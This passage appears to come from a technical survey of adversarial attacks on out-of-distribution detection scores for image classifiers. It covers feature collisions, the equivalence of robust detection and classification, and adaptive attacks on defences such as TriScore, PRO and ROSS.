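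Gorton and Lewis increased superposition in small artificial networks, which represent 100 features with 20 hidden units, by making the features rarer, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they counted active features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to separate overlapping features. In the ResNet's last stage, PGD raised the average number of active features per image from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack raised it only to 128. They say they can't vary superposition directly in a real network, so they can't tell how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

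Ordinary unfamiliar images activate fewer features than familiar ones, in line with the familiarity hypothesis, but PGD can apparently make an image activate far more, as in the jump to 351. The comparison is loose because Dietterich and Guyer counted neurons, and Gorton and Lewis attacked the labels of familiar images. If superposition is the main cause, a high score under attack may reflect many weak overlaps with familiar features, even if the image contains no familiar pattern.

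### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly tests whether the MSP or the energy score depends on non-robust features, and the indirect evidence is mixed. If these features supplied most of the useful information, adversarial training should make the scores worse on ordinary images. Chen and colleagues did find a drop of about four points on CIFAR-10. But *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares a standard network with one it describes as adversarially robust, and both scores do better on the robust network. The MSP rises from 89.83% to 91.63% and the energy score from 90.00% to 91.39%, although the two networks also differ in ways other than robustness.

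Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, but their adversarially trained networks were also less accurate. Among the networks no more accurate than the standard one, detection improved with accuracy, most steeply for scores such as the MSP. Adversarial training also narrows the gaps between logits, so losing fragile features is only one possible reason for weaker detection.

A cleaner comparison would be to train the same network separately on the mainly robust and mainly non-robust training sets that Ilyas and colleagues built, stop both runs at the same clean accuracy, and measure the AUROC of both scores on ordinary ID and OOD images. If the scores from the network trained on non-robust features separated ID from OOD images well, fragile features would be sufficient for detection. If the other network's scores did just as well, fragile features would be unnecessary. One would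 also have to attack both networks to check that their robustness differs, because Li and colleagues found only limited robustness after training on the robust set.

One could adapt the relabelling experiment to find out what a score attack adds to an image. One would use PGD to raise the energy scores of blurred noise images above the detector's threshold, label each image with the class the network now predicts, then train a new classifier on these images and test it on clean photographs. A control classifier should be trained on the unattacked noise with the same labels, in case a bluish patch already looks a little like an aeroplane. The procedure would then be repeated with the MSP. The explanations above imply different results for these experiments.

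| Explanation | What raises the noise's score | Can the new classifier label clean photographs? | Does the attack transfer to other networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful fragile features | Faint patterns of a real class | Better than the control | Often |
| Bugs | Oddities of one network | No better than the control | Rarely |
| Shortcuts | Patterns that help only one kind of training | Yes, but poorly if it first learns without labels | Mostly to networks trained on labels |
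| Superposition | Many features that overlap with familiar ones | Better than the control | If other networks have similar overlaps |

A success would not distinguish useful fragile features from superposition, because Gorton and Lewis expect overlapping features to also carry real information about the classes. To tell them apart, one would also have to count the active features in the attacked noise and check whether most belong to the predicted class or to unrelated ones.

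## Could any score computed on the classifier's features resist an optimiser?

A score computed on the features can withstand every attack only if small pixel changes can't make OOD and ID images produce the same features. Any such score has the form

score(x) = g(h(x))

where g is some function that turns a feature vector into a number. The MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score all fit, because the logits are weighted sums of the features. So does the distance from h(x) to the nearest features of a training image. Lorenz and colleagues sort their 16 post-hoc detectors by whether they use features, logits or probabilities, and most of them fit too. Some detectors don't, because they also use earlier layers. ODIN doesn't quite fit either, because it nudges the image along a gradient before scoring it, and two images with identical features can have different gradients.

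### One match defeats every formula

Suppose an attacker finds a permitted change δ to an OOD image o such that

h(o + δ) = h(x)

for some ID image x. Then g(h(o + δ)) = g(h(x)) for every g, so the detector accepts both images or rejects both, and one of those decisions is wrong. This collision argument uses nothing beyond the definition of a function. It applies to a one-line formula and equally to a second network trained on millions of feature vectors. Adding randomness to g doesn't help, because identical features would still have the same chance of acceptance.

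If the attacker can make the features of every OOD image match those of any ID image in the test set, the best target is the ID image with the highest score. No ID image then scores above an attacked OOD image, so the AUROC can't exceed 50%, counting ties as half. With 1,000 ID images that all have different scores, the AUROC would be 0.05%.

### The exact condition

Let R_ID be the set of all feature vectors that an attacker can produce from ID images within the budget, and R_OOD the set they can produce from OOD images. Some g separates the two kinds of image under every permitted attack if and only if

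R_ID ∩ R_OOD = ∅

The proof again follows from the definitions. If some vector v belongs to both sets, g(v) would have to be both above and below the threshold. If no vector belongs to both, let g be 1 on R_ID and 0 elsewhere, with a threshold of 0.5. When the attacker can alter only OOD images, R_ID shrinks to the features of unaltered ID images, which makes the condition easier to meet.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, prove a more general result for any finite set of images from two classes. They don't discuss OOD detection, but "ID" and "OOD" can serve as the two classes. They connect two images of different classes whenever an attacker who may alter both can make their features coincide. If q_u is the probability that a detector handles image u correctly under the worst attack, then every connected pair satisfies

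q_u + q_v ≤ 1

Conversely, for any set of probabilities that satisfies all these inequalities, some g achieves them. Suppose a test has 100 ID and 100 OOD images, and 80 of these 200 images form 40 separate colliding pairs. Every detector then makes at least 40 errors on average.

Each pair also has a smallest budget at which it collides. For raw pixels, this is half the distance between the images, because each can move to the midpoint. Features can lower this budget but never raise it. For a linear layer and a budget measured in Euclidean length, it is half the length of the part of the difference that affects the layer's output. If two images differ only by 0.3 in one pixel value and 0.4 in another, their pixels collide at a budget of 0.25. If the layer ignores only the second value, their features collide at 0.15.

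### Near matches

Attackers rarely get an exact match, but they may not need one. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for g, which means that the score never changes by more than L times the distance the features move:

|g(u) − g(v)| ≤ L ‖u − v‖

If an attacker brings the features of an OOD image within η of an ID image's features h(x), the two images' scores differ by at most Lη. So if the ID image passes the threshold by at least Lη, the attacked image passes too.

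For the energy score, L is at most the length of the longest row of weights in the output layer, because the gradient of the energy with respect to the features is an average of those rows, weighted by the class probabilities. If the longest row has length 1.5 and the attacker gets within a distance of 2, the two energy scores differ by at most 3.

The bound also gives an exact condition for a safety margin. Let D be the smallest distance between R_ID and R_OOD. No g with Lipschitz constant L can keep the scores of the two sets more than LD apart. The function

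g(v) = L × (distance from v to R_OOD)

achieves that gap, since it is 0 on R_OOD and at least LD on R_ID. If D is 0.5 and the designer wants a gap of 10, then L must be at least 20.

A steep score can still be robust if its steep part, say a fall from 10 to 0, lies in a gap that no attacked image can enter. But the designer has to find that gap from a limited number of examples, usually without seeing the OOD images. If the score is steep in the wrong place, small feature changes will move it a long way.

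### How closely can an attacker copy features?

For large photographs, the evidence suggests that attackers can bring one image's features very close to another's. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered a source image to make the network's internal activations resemble those of an unrelated guide image. They capped the change to each colour value, usually at 10/255, and minimised the Euclidean distance between the two sets of activations with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients.

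Most of their experiments used CaffeNet, an early network trained on ImageNet. Its last layer before the logits has 4,096 activations, written here as h(x). The table gives the average distance from the altered source to the guide, as a share of the original distance. The attack targeted h(x) in the first and last rows and the second convolutional layer in the middle row.

| Layer under attack | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 | 25/255 |
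|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features before the logits | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Second convolutional layer | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Features, random weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

At 10/255 the attack removed 88% of the distance between the features, although the picture still looked like the source. In a sample of 100 pairs, the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95 times and never the source's, even though the attack had not used labels.

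The copied features also looked ordinary. In 71% of pairs the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the features of training images, and in 95% they shared at least two. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian model to features near the guide and found that it fitted the altered images well, but not images made only to change the label. A detector that looks for unusual features would therefore have trouble with an attacker who copies the features of a real ID image.

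Still, these are not exact collisions, so a sufficiently steep g could in principle use the remaining 12% of the distance to tell the images apart. The source images also came mostly from ImageNet, so the experiment largely turned one familiar class into another. A network with random weights was also vulnerable, so the attack can evidently succeed even when the network hasn't learned the source's class. However, a direct test would start from OOD images.

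On small or hand-drawn images, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to raise the attack's budget until traces of the guide became visible. Most of the score attacks above used images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the ImageNet figures may not apply to them. On a network fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the attack easily matched the guide's logits but often couldn't match its features. A score that uses all the features might therefore be harder to fool on that network than one that uses only the logits.

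They also tested whether a linear approximation explains the attack by replacing the network with its Jacobian at the source image and optimising against that. The altered images kept at least 80% of their original distance to the guide. Copying features as closely as the full attack does therefore depends on recomputing the gradient as the image changes, and an attacker who computes it only once will underestimate what is possible.

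Ordinary label attacks don't usually produce collisions. *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) reconstructed images from the features of adversarial examples and found that the features still contained high-level information about the original image. It attributes this to the attacks' objectives, which use only the logits or the softmax. A detector could use this information to catch a label attack but still fail against an attacker who also optimises the features.

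PGD is also poor at finding exact collisions, according to Bhagoji and colleagues, so its failure to match two images' features doesn't show that their reachable sets are disjoint. They wrote a separate algorithm for ReLU networks, which solves a convex problem within one linear region and then moves to a neighbouring region if that lowers the required budget. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, they found that layers with fewer outputs than inputs, and the information ReLU discards, could make networks significantly less robust. Their search can stop early and miss collisions, so the best possible detector may be worse than they calculate, but it can't be better.

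### What the last layer discards

The output layer makes matching easier still. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 features and ten logits, and it computes

z = W h(x) + b

where W has 10 rows and 512 columns. The rank of W is at most 10, so at least 502 independent directions u in feature space satisfy Wu = 0. Moving the features any distance along such a direction changes no logit, and so leaves the energy score, the maximum logit and the MSP exactly as they were. The MSP has at least 503 such directions, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it either.

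Moving along these directions doesn't change the energy score, so they don't help an attacker raise it. But a difference between ID and OOD images may lie along them, and the energy score can't use it. An attacker imitating an ID image's energy score can ignore these 502 directions and doesn't need to match all ten logits, since energy is a single number. However, a ReLU network can't produce negative features, so not every point along these directions corresponds to a real image.

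*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) calls this the null space vulnerability of the energy score. It describes a second weakness in directions that affect the logits only slightly. If u is a unit vector perpendicular to all the invisible directions, adding u to the features moves the logits by at least σ_min, the smallest nonzero singular value of W. When σ_min is small, the features can move a long way with almost no change in energy.

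They added a linear layer that reduces the number of features and, in some runs, a training penalty proportional to 1/σ_min. The base methods, VOS and Dream-OOD, already train the network with synthetic outliers, so the results aren't about scores added to an unchanged classifier. The table gives averages over five runs. Its counts of invisible directions are based on the reduced features and assume that W has full rank.

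| Trained on | Method | Features | Invisible directions | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VOS | 128 | 118 | 33.66% | 92.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | VOS, reduced, with penalty | 96 | 86 | 28.22% | 94.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | VOS, reduced | 10 | 0 | 37.61% | 92.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dream-OOD | 512 | 412 | 50.96% | 88.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dream-OOD, reduced | 100 | 0 | 42.77% | 89.98% |
| ImageNet-100 | Dream-OOD | 512 | 412 | 39.33% | 91.84% |
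| ImageNet-100 | Dream-OOD, reduced, with penalty | 100 | 0 | 36.50% | 92.74% |

Removing the last layer's null space helped on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10 it worsened the FPR95 and cut the classifier's accuracy from 94.83% to 91.95%, and the best version kept 86 invisible directions. The penalty was also unreliable without the extra layer, raising the FPR95 on ImageNet-100 from 39.33% to about 65%.

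Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so reducing 512 features to 100 before computing 100 logits still leaves at least 412 of the original directions with no effect on the logits. The extra layer moves the null space back by one layer. The gains must therefore come from how the network trains with the narrower layer, which may include learning better features. Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested only clean OOD images, so none of these figures measures resistance to PGD.

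### The case against impossibility

An attacker can't change every score. A score that always equals 5 is perfectly robust, though it is useless, with an AUROC of 50%. The interesting case is a score that is both robust and informative, which the condition on reachable sets allows whenever the sets are disjoint.

A score could resist an optimiser by using only directions in feature space that small pixel changes barely affect. Suppose ID images have the two features (3, 5) and OOD images have (1, 1), and an attacker's pixel budget allows changes of up to 0.3 in the first feature and 6 in the second. If the score is the sum of the features, it is 8 for ID images and 2 for OOD images, but an attack can raise the OOD score to 8.3. If the score is the first feature alone, an attacked OOD image reaches at most 1.3, while an attacked ID image never falls below 2.7.

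In general, let P project the features onto the chosen directions, and let r be the furthest that any permitted change can move P h(x). If the projected ID and OOD features are more than 2r apart, then by the triangle inequality the attacker can't make them overlap, and the distance from the projected ID features gives a robust score. In practice, the designer has to find directions that have a small r but still separate ID images from OOD images.

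*Robust Feature Inference* (2023) develops a similar idea for predicting class labels. It defines how robustly a feature in the layer before the logits predicts each class, and proves a lower bound on that robustness under an assumption about noise. It then selects the subspace of a given dimension with the highest bound and projects the features of an already trained network onto it. One would still have to show that the selected directions also distinguish ID images from OOD ones.

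We know little about how much robust information an ordinary network's features contain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) looks for it by altering test images with the method that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their mainly robust training set, so that only robust features are useful for predicting the labels. An ordinary network that does well on these images must respond to some robust features.

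That still wouldn't give a robust score. An ordinary network could mix robust and fragile patterns in the same activations, which the paper's subtitle calls "entanglement". If changing a fragile pattern shifts the activations along every useful direction, no fixed projection can separate the robust patterns from the fragile ones. A test for detection would run PGD on each projection to estimate r, then compare r with the gap between ID and OOD images.

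*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves that rejecting inputs can help against an attacker who can move the features any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace. If a classifier must label every point in feature space, this attacker defeats it on at least one class with a probability of nearly one half. A classifier that may abstain can do much better. The paper's classifier gives the label of the nearest training image if that image's features lie within a distance τ of the input's, and otherwise abstains.

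With n₂ features, an attacker confined to n₃ dimensions, m training images and a distance r to the nearest training image of another class, the chance of a successful attack is at most

m × [ cτ / (r √(1 − n₃/n₂)) ]^(n₂ − n₃)

The theorem requires τ to be small relative to the distance r, and c is a constant. With 512 features, a 10-dimensional attack, 50,000 training images and a bracketed term equal to 0.5, the bound is below 10⁻¹⁴⁶. The classifier accepts only points in small balls around the training images, and in so many dimensions a random subspace almost never passes through a ball around an image from another class.

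This result depends on the attacker being unable to choose the subspace. Balcan and colleagues point out that an attacker who can move the features any distance in any direction always wins. A PGD attacker falls between these two cases. The Jacobian of 512 features with respect to 3,072 pixel values can have rank 512, in which case the attacker can start moving the features in any direction, though not equally far in each. Experiments by Sabour and colleagues suggest that on large photographs an attacker can aim for the neighbourhood of a particular image, which is where a nearest-neighbour rule accepts.

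A more basic way to avoid the collision argument is to let g use earlier layers. If g can use the pixels, two images collide only when an attacker can make them identical. If the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255 in both images, the originals must differ by at most 16/255 at every value. A photograph of a mailbox and one of a stop sign differ by far more, so some function of the pixels separates them robustly.

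An early layer may retain enough of the image for the same reasoning to hold. CaffeNet's second convolutional layer has 186,624 values, more than the 154,587 in the input, though this doesn't guarantee that it keeps all the information. With perturbations limited to 10/255, Sabour and colleagues could remove only 34% of the distance in that layer. But finding a robust g there amounts to training a new detector on something close to the raw image. Such a detector may well be possible, but it would no longer be a formula that takes little compute to apply to the classifier's last features.

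### Why robust detection would be surprising

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that being able to reject a suspicious image without knowing its correct label helps a detector less than one would expect. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject images. It is robust at distance ε on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

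One can turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust within ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x′, the classifier works as follows.

1. Run the detector on x′. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and output its label.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

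Suppose the attacker moved the clean image x by at most ε/2 to get x′. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and a robust detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and therefore within ε of x. The detector accepts that image, so its label must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

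A second theorem shows the converse, that a classifier robust within ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust within ε. The detector rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to some image within ε/2 of it. Together the theorems show that robust detection and robust classification are equivalent, apart from the factor of two and the computation the search requires. For a deep network, the search is impractical because it must cover every possible image in the neighbourhood.

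Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. A detector that is 90% robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies an inefficient classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255. The best classifier at the time, trained without external data, reached about 79%. He examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. For example, the published results of a Mahalanobis detector at 20/255 implied at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, compared with 59% for the best known classifier. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones designed with knowledge of the detector.

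Results for certified classifiers and detectors, whose robustness is proven, closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier guarantees 39% accuracy at 4/255, and one certified detector guarantees 37% at 8/255.

None of this proves that robust detectors are impossible. People recognise objects despite tiny pixel changes, so robust classifiers presumably exist, and the theorem doesn't rule out building one. It also allows for an efficient robust detector if robust classification requires a lot of computation. Tramèr is sceptical because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but it is hard to make that robustness generalise to new ones. His construction requires no extra training data, so a strong detector would imply a breakthrough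 in robust classification that extra computation hasn't so far produced.

The theorem doesn't directly cover OOD detection, because its detector protects the labels of ID images, while an OOD image has no correct label among the classes. We can still apply it formally if we fix a distribution of OOD images and treat "ID" and "OOD" as the two labels. It then implies that allowing a detector to output "unsure" could at most double the distance within which it is robust. It doesn't establish how hard it is to separate ID from OOD images robustly. Separating them might be easier than telling cats from dogs if the OOD images are all house numbers, and harder if they can be anything.

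The theorem applies directly when users take a low score to mean "do not trust this label", because the classifier and its score then form a detector as Tramèr defines it. If an energy threshold caught every harmful label attack within 8/255, it could be combined with an ordinary, non-robust network and a very long search to yield a classifier robust within 4/255.

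## What happens when a defended score is attacked directly?

Defences for post-hoc scores usually perform best against attacks that ignore them, and lose much of their gain once the attacker also optimises against them. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026), for example, combines three signals from an unchanged classifier, because an attack that preserves one signal will often disturb another. Its detector had a higher average AUROC than all 15 baselines against attacks on the label. When the attacks also targeted the detector, 86% to 99% of the images, depending on the network, were misclassified and passed as familiar.

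### Three signals from one classifier

TriScore measures abnormality, so its negative is a score in the sense used here. One of its signals is the negative of the energy score, computed after subtracting each logit's average over familiar images from that logit.

Another signal estimates how far an image's features are from a change of label. It uses the margin Δ, which is the top logit minus the average of the next four, and the gradient g of that margin with respect to a late layer's features:

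Δ² / ‖g‖²

If the margin fell at a constant rate, this would be the squared distance that the features must move to reduce it to zero. A small distance counts as abnormal. With a margin of 4, the distance is 2 if the gradient has length 2, but 0.5 if it has length 8.

The remaining signal compares the class probabilities for the image, its mirror image and a slightly enlarged centre crop. A familiar photograph should get similar probabilities in all three views.

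TriScore standardises its three signals on familiar images and gives more weight to any unusually high signal. Suppose the boundary signal is 3 standard deviations above normal, the other two are at their averages, and extra weight starts at 0.5. The boundary signal then gets 97% of the weight, and the combined value is 2.9, compared with 1.0 for a plain average.

Gursoy and Mansard tested four ImageNet networks with ten attacks on the label. The attacks with a per-pixel budget could change each pixel by at most 4/255. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for separating clean photographs from attacked ones.

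| Network | MSP | Energy | Best baseline | TriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.64 | 54.60 | 60.39 | 62.11 |
| RegNet | 61.40 | 70.29 | 71.09 | 72.04 |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.43 | 59.57 | 61.99 | 63.11 |
| Swin-T | 59.99 | 59.40 | 65.43 | 65.91 |

TriScore leads the best baseline by less than 2 points on every network. On ordinary OOD images, seven of the baselines have a higher average AUROC than TriScore.

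The label attacks may also have been fairly mild. Under PGD, the energy score had an AUROC of 49.4% on the ResNet-50 here, whereas Lorenz and colleagues measured 0.1% with the same kind of network and budget. Both tests build on OpenOOD, so the difference probably comes from settings such as the number of steps or when the attack stops.

### Attacking all three at once

For the adaptive attack, Gursoy and Mansard gave PGD two aims: raise the cross-entropy L on the true label, and lower TriScore's abnormality S. At each step they scaled both gradients to length 1 and combined them:

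v = ∇L / ‖∇L‖ − λ ∇S / ‖∇S‖

PGD then moved each pixel value according to the sign of v. The number λ sets the weight on evading the detector. Without the scaling, the longer gradient would dominate.

The attack ran for 40 steps at 4/255 on 2,000 familiar images per network. It succeeded on an image if the final label was wrong and TriScore stayed below the threshold that flags 5% of clean familiar images. The table gives the success rate in percent.

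| Network | λ = 0 (label attack only) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 |

On Swin-T, the label attack succeeds against TriScore on only 16.3% of images, but the success rate is 98.9% with λ at 0.25.

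The low rates on the right of the table come from a poor choice of λ. The ResNet-50 mislabelled 24.4% of the images before any attack and the RegNet 14.7%, almost exactly the attack's success rates against them at λ = 4. At that setting, the attack used its perturbation to evade the detector and changed few labels. Someone who had tried only λ = 4 might have concluded that TriScore withstands adaptive attacks.

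Even the best rates are lower bounds, because each attack was run only once, without restarts. At the best λ, the attack changed the labels of at least 99.7% of the images that the classifiers had labelled correctly, so the detector was the only remaining obstacle.

Combining signals helps little here because one kind of image satisfies all of them. If a wrong class has by far the largest logit in all three views, the energy score is high, the margin is wide and the views agree. The attacker can also adjust about 150,000 colour values in a typical ImageNet input, but has to control only the loss and three signals. If the four gradients are linearly independent, some small step improves all four at once, and the same reasoning would apply to ten signals.

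The attacked images also got past detectors that the attack had not targeted. The MSP, the maximum logit, the energy score, GEN and a score based on gradient length each missed at least 99% of the attacked images at a threshold that flags 5% of clean images. One would expect this of scores whose gradients share a logit Jacobian.

Gursoy and Mansard accept that TriScore isn't robust to an attacker who knows about it. They suggest that making the weighting step random or non-differentiable might help, because the attacker would then have no clean gradient to follow.

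### Steps without a usable gradient

That remedy has a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine learning conference, found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, and developed ways around such defences. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten published detectors of adversarial examples, mostly by writing new attack objectives that included the detector.

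The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the ways a defence can spoil gradients. It can make them non-existent, incorrect or random, or cause them to vanish or explode. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) stresses that the harmful perturbations still exist and are only harder to find.

If a step has no useful derivative, the attacker can substitute one. Suppose a detector rounds every pixel value to the nearest sixteenth before computing the energy score. The derivative of rounding is 0 almost everywhere, so PGD gets no useful gradient from the score. But rounding roughly preserves its input, so the attacker can compute the score with the real rounding step and compute the gradient as if that step weren't there. For example, a pixel value of 0.52 rounds to 0.5. If the attacker adds 8/255, the value becomes 0.551 and rounds to 0.5625, so the network's input changes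 by about twice as much as the attacker's pixel.

The attack on TriScore uses a mild form of the same trick. An exact gradient of Δ²/‖g‖² would require second derivatives, because g is itself a gradient. Gursoy and Mansard recomputed ‖g‖² at every step but treated it as a constant when differentiating, and this rough gradient was enough for the attack to work.

Against randomness, the attacker averages. If a detector adds random noise η to the image before scoring it, the attacker can raise the expected score, using

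∇ E[S(x + η)] = E[∇S(x + η)]

and estimating the right-hand side from several noise draws. This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose the average gradient for one pixel value is 0.01, but individual draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single draw has the correct sign 54% of the time, and the average of 100 draws has it 84% of the time. Even 54% is useful when the attack changes thousands of pixels over many steps.

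Either method can fail, because a substitute derivative can be too crude and averaging can require a lot of computation. A failed attack therefore doesn't settle whether the defence is robust. A common check is to compare PGD with an attack that uses no gradients. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual list of five warning signs misses some cases. They focus on defences that add noise to the network.

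### Moving the image before scoring it

Some detectors use the attacker's own method and change the image slightly before scoring it. ODIN moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the softmax confidence, on the expectation that familiar images will gain more. PRO, introduced in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moves the image in the direction that lowers the score, expecting OOD images to lose more. It takes several steps and keeps the lowest score along the way:

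g*(x) = min{ g(x₀), g(x₁), …, g(x_K) }

Here g is an existing score, such as the MSP, and x₀ is the original image.

PRO gives better results than ODIN on ordinary images. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the average AUROC is 89.83% for the MSP, 86.26% for ODIN and 90.06% for PRO with the MSP. PRO also lowers the FPR95 from 37.21% to 31.38%, while ODIN raises it to 63.81%. According to the paper, ODIN adds false confidence to OOD images that resemble familiar ones, while the familiar images gain little because their confidence is already high. PRO helps less on ImageNet, where the scores of familiar images also fall considerably.

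Each method works best against an attacker who shifts scores in the same direction as the method does, because the method also shifts the scores of clean images. If the attacker has already lowered the scores of familiar images, PRO can't lower them much further, but it can still lower the scores of clean OOD images. Likewise, ODIN can't raise the scores of OOD images much further if the attacker has already raised them, but it can still raise the scores of clean familiar images.

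Stoica and colleagues measured this asymmetry at 4/255 on CIFAR-100. When PGD raises the scores of OOD images, ODIN has an AUROC of 31.4%, compared with 21.8% for the plain MSP. When PGD lowers the scores of ID images, ODIN does worse than the MSP, at 27.8% compared with 32.4%. (Their text swaps the two ODIN figures, but the order in their table is the one that fits their explanation.)

PRO shows the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With GEN as the base score, it raises the AUROC from 26.0% to 56.0% when PGD lowers the scores of ID images, but only from 3.5% to 10.5% when PGD raises the scores of OOD images.

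A perfect version of PRO would give a guarantee. Suppose it could find the lowest score anywhere within a radius at least as large as the attacker's budget. An attacked image o + δ lies within that radius of the original OOD image o, so the search would include o itself, and

g*(o + δ) ≤ g(o)

No permitted attack could then raise an OOD image above its original score. But the search would also lower each familiar image's score as far as a perfect attack could. The guaranteed AUROC would therefore be only the base score's AUROC when an attacker lowers the familiar images' scores. For the MSP on CIFAR-10, PGD attacks show that this is at most 68.4% at 2/255 and 27.9% at 8/255.

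In practice PRO searches a much smaller area. For CIFAR-10 with GEN as the base score, the supplement to *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives example settings of five steps of 0.001 each. These steps apply to normalised images, in which each colour channel has been divided by its standard deviation of about 0.25, so they add up to at most about 0.3/255 on the original pixel scale. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the image about 25 times as far, so PRO can't undo the change.

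### Taking the median over noisy copies

ROSS, the defence that Stoica and colleagues propose, avoids choosing a direction. It makes 25 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and computes an existing score for every copy. It then takes the median M of the 25 scores and their median absolute deviation D, which is the median distance of the scores from M. The final score is

min(τ, M) + max(0, M − τ) × (1 + λ/D)

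where τ is the value that 95% of familiar images exceed, and λ (unrelated to the λ in the attack on TriScore) is 0.05. A median below τ stays as it is. A median above τ earns a bonus, which is larger when the noisy scores agree. With τ = 5 and M = 7, the final score is 7.2 if D is 0.5 and 9 if D is 0.05.

The table gives the AUROC in percent at 8/255. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Score | CIFAR-10, ID pushed down | CIFAR-10, OOD pushed up | CIFAR-100, ID pushed down | CIFAR-100, OOD pushed up |
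|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN, undefended | 26.0 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| ROSS with MSP | 52.3 | 52.7 | 38.0 | 37.5 |
| ROSS with energy | 57.0 | 51.2 | 43.8 | 43.9 |
| ROSS with GEN | 56.9 | 54.3 | 43.7 | 43.9 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 59.1 | 58.8 | 42.6 | 44.7 |

On CIFAR-10, ROSS turns an almost completely reversed ranking into one slightly better than guessing. Unlike ODIN and PRO, it protects about equally in both directions. But the detector still isn't usable at this budget, because its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is 82% to 94% and its ranking on CIFAR-100 is still reversed.

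Stronger noise makes ROSS more resistant up to a point, but it also makes ordinary OOD images harder to detect. The next table shows the AUROC of ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10 at different noise levels.

| Noise | No attack | 8/255, ID pushed down | 8/255, OOD pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 44.82 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 54.90 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 56.85 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 55.80 | 50.46 |

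Stoica and colleagues chose 0.1 and describe the loss on clean images as minimal. The loss looks larger when ROSS is compared with plain GEN. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an AUROC for GEN of 90.30% on CIFAR-10 and 80.23% on CIFAR-100. With the same benchmark and network design, ROSS has 84.72% and 69.83%, a loss of about 10 points on CIFAR-100 before any attack.

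The bonus in ROSS also depends on scores being more stable around familiar images than around unfamiliar ones, which is true only for some classifiers. Used alone as a score with GEN, stability has an AUROC of 70.45% on CIFAR-10, as expected. But its AUROC is only 34.35% on CIFAR-100 and 38.44% on ImageNet, where the scores of familiar images are usually less stable. On those two datasets, ROSS is at most a tenth of a point better than the median alone, so nearly all of its benefit comes from the smoothing.

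All of the attacks in these tables follow the gradient of the base score, such as GEN or energy, rather than that of ROSS, so the figures show how well ROSS resists an attack meant for the score inside it. An attacker who targets ROSS itself could exploit the bonus. In the example with τ = 5 and M = 7, shrinking D from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the final score from 9 to 27 without changing the median. The existing attacks are designed only to make the score high, but an attack that also made it flat around the image would get that increase.

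Stoica and colleagues ran one adaptive test, described in their supplement, using EOT against ROSS on CIFAR-10 with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. The AUROC was about 3 points higher than under the ordinary attack on the base score, which they take as evidence that their main figures aren't too optimistic. They also cite earlier work in which EOT had no advantage over ordinary PGD unless the noise was at least 0.5, because the averaged gradients are less precise.

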